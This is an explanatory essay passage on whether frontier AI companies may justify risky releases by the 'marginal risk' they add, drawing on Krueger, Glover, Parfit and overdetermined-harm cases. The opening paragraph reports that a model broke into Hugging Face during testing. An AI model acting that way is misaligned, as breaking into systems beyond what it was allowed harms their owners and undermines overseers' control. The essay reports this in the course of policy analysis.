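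OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August that it was rewriting the document, after finding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks and after another model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The clause about competitors may therefore change.

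### Why a careful company might match a careless one

The companies have a reasonable case. Suppose three equally good models are available, every attacker knows all three, and one of them helps anybody who asks. The other two companies would not prevent any attacks by refusing dangerous requests. Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, and a rival that skips such monitoring can spend the money on a better model.

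Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind's policy says some protections work well only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

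In the example with three models, though, the three companies could stop the attacks by acting together. The companies' case is therefore also an argument for rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepts this and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must show their systems are safe, and whether they have.

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to making marginal risk an accepted standard for AI companies. He compares such a company to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. The laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable if another one turned out to be just as careless. Krueger also argues that a company can pass any test of added risk by taking smaller steps, and that the test discourages companies from agreeing to stop together. With only three to ten leading developers, he expects each to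 contribute between a tenth and a third of the total risk, and even a tenth is far too much if the total is a serious risk of human extinction.

One reply is that developers' contributions are not so easy to separate. In an invented example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The table compares this example with Krueger's laboratories, assuming that the laboratories' accidents are independent.

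| Number of developers or laboratories | Chance of AI catastrophe | Added by the last developer | Monthly chance of a pandemic | Added by the last laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

The third developer adds much less than a third of the risk, because the catastrophe would probably have happened anyway. Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple and said it works better when the risks are small. When each laboratory's risk is small, a second careless laboratory almost doubles the danger, so "others are doing it too" is a bad excuse even if only marginal risk counts.

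Another reply is that people at careful AI companies mostly defend their work because they think their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome, not because it adds little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an official standard, not individuals' motives. The reply also changes what a company has to prove, because showing that its model adds no risk doesn't show that the model makes anyone safer.

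### When the harm would have happened anyway

Harm is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, such as when each of several causes would have been enough alone. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If one mine had protected him, the other four would still have made him ill. Each company can truthfully say that its negligence made no difference, but four of the five together could have saved him. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

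Meta's definition of a critical model has the same problem as the mines' excuse. If two companies release equally dangerous models, either model could lead to the catastrophe without the other, so neither would be critical on a literal reading. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. In another, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. One week, each bandit steals a whole plate. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean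 Counting*, 2013).

Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total, which is 100 beans, or one person's lunch. A release that adds 2% to a risk is like a single bean. Its effect may be too small to detect, but ten such releases add 22%, and each developer has contributed part of that increase.

Glover was more lenient. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he thought an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but that people often overlook an act's other effects. He gave the example of a spiral in which a party loses support, voting for it then looks like a waste, and it loses more. A company that drops a safeguard could start a similar spiral if its competitors then feel free to drop theirs, even if the first change had no direct effect on attacks.

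Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither changes the outcome, but Parfit argued that both act wrongly because together they kill someone. On his view, an AI company could be wrong to release a dangerous model even if an identical one were already available. On Glover's view, it would depend on whether the release had any further effects.

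### Does it change the total, and is the total acceptable?

A company can be right that its release adds almost nothing even when the combined risk is far too high. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people would accept at most a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, existing AI systems have raised it to 3%, and one more would raise it to 3.01%. Blocking the new system would leave the risk at 3%. To bring it down to 1%, someone would have to change the systems already in use.

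Conversely, a release that triples a yearly risk from 0.001% to 0.003% adds a lot in relative terms, but people might accept the total risk in return for a useful product.

A company can at least try to estimate what its own release changes. It can't decide for everyone else how much total risk is acceptable, and it usually lacks the information about other companies' systems needed to calculate the total. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure them, so that outsiders can compare companies and a developer can't satisfy its own policy just by choosing a convenient baseline. Any delay is more harmful with open models, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model but can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.
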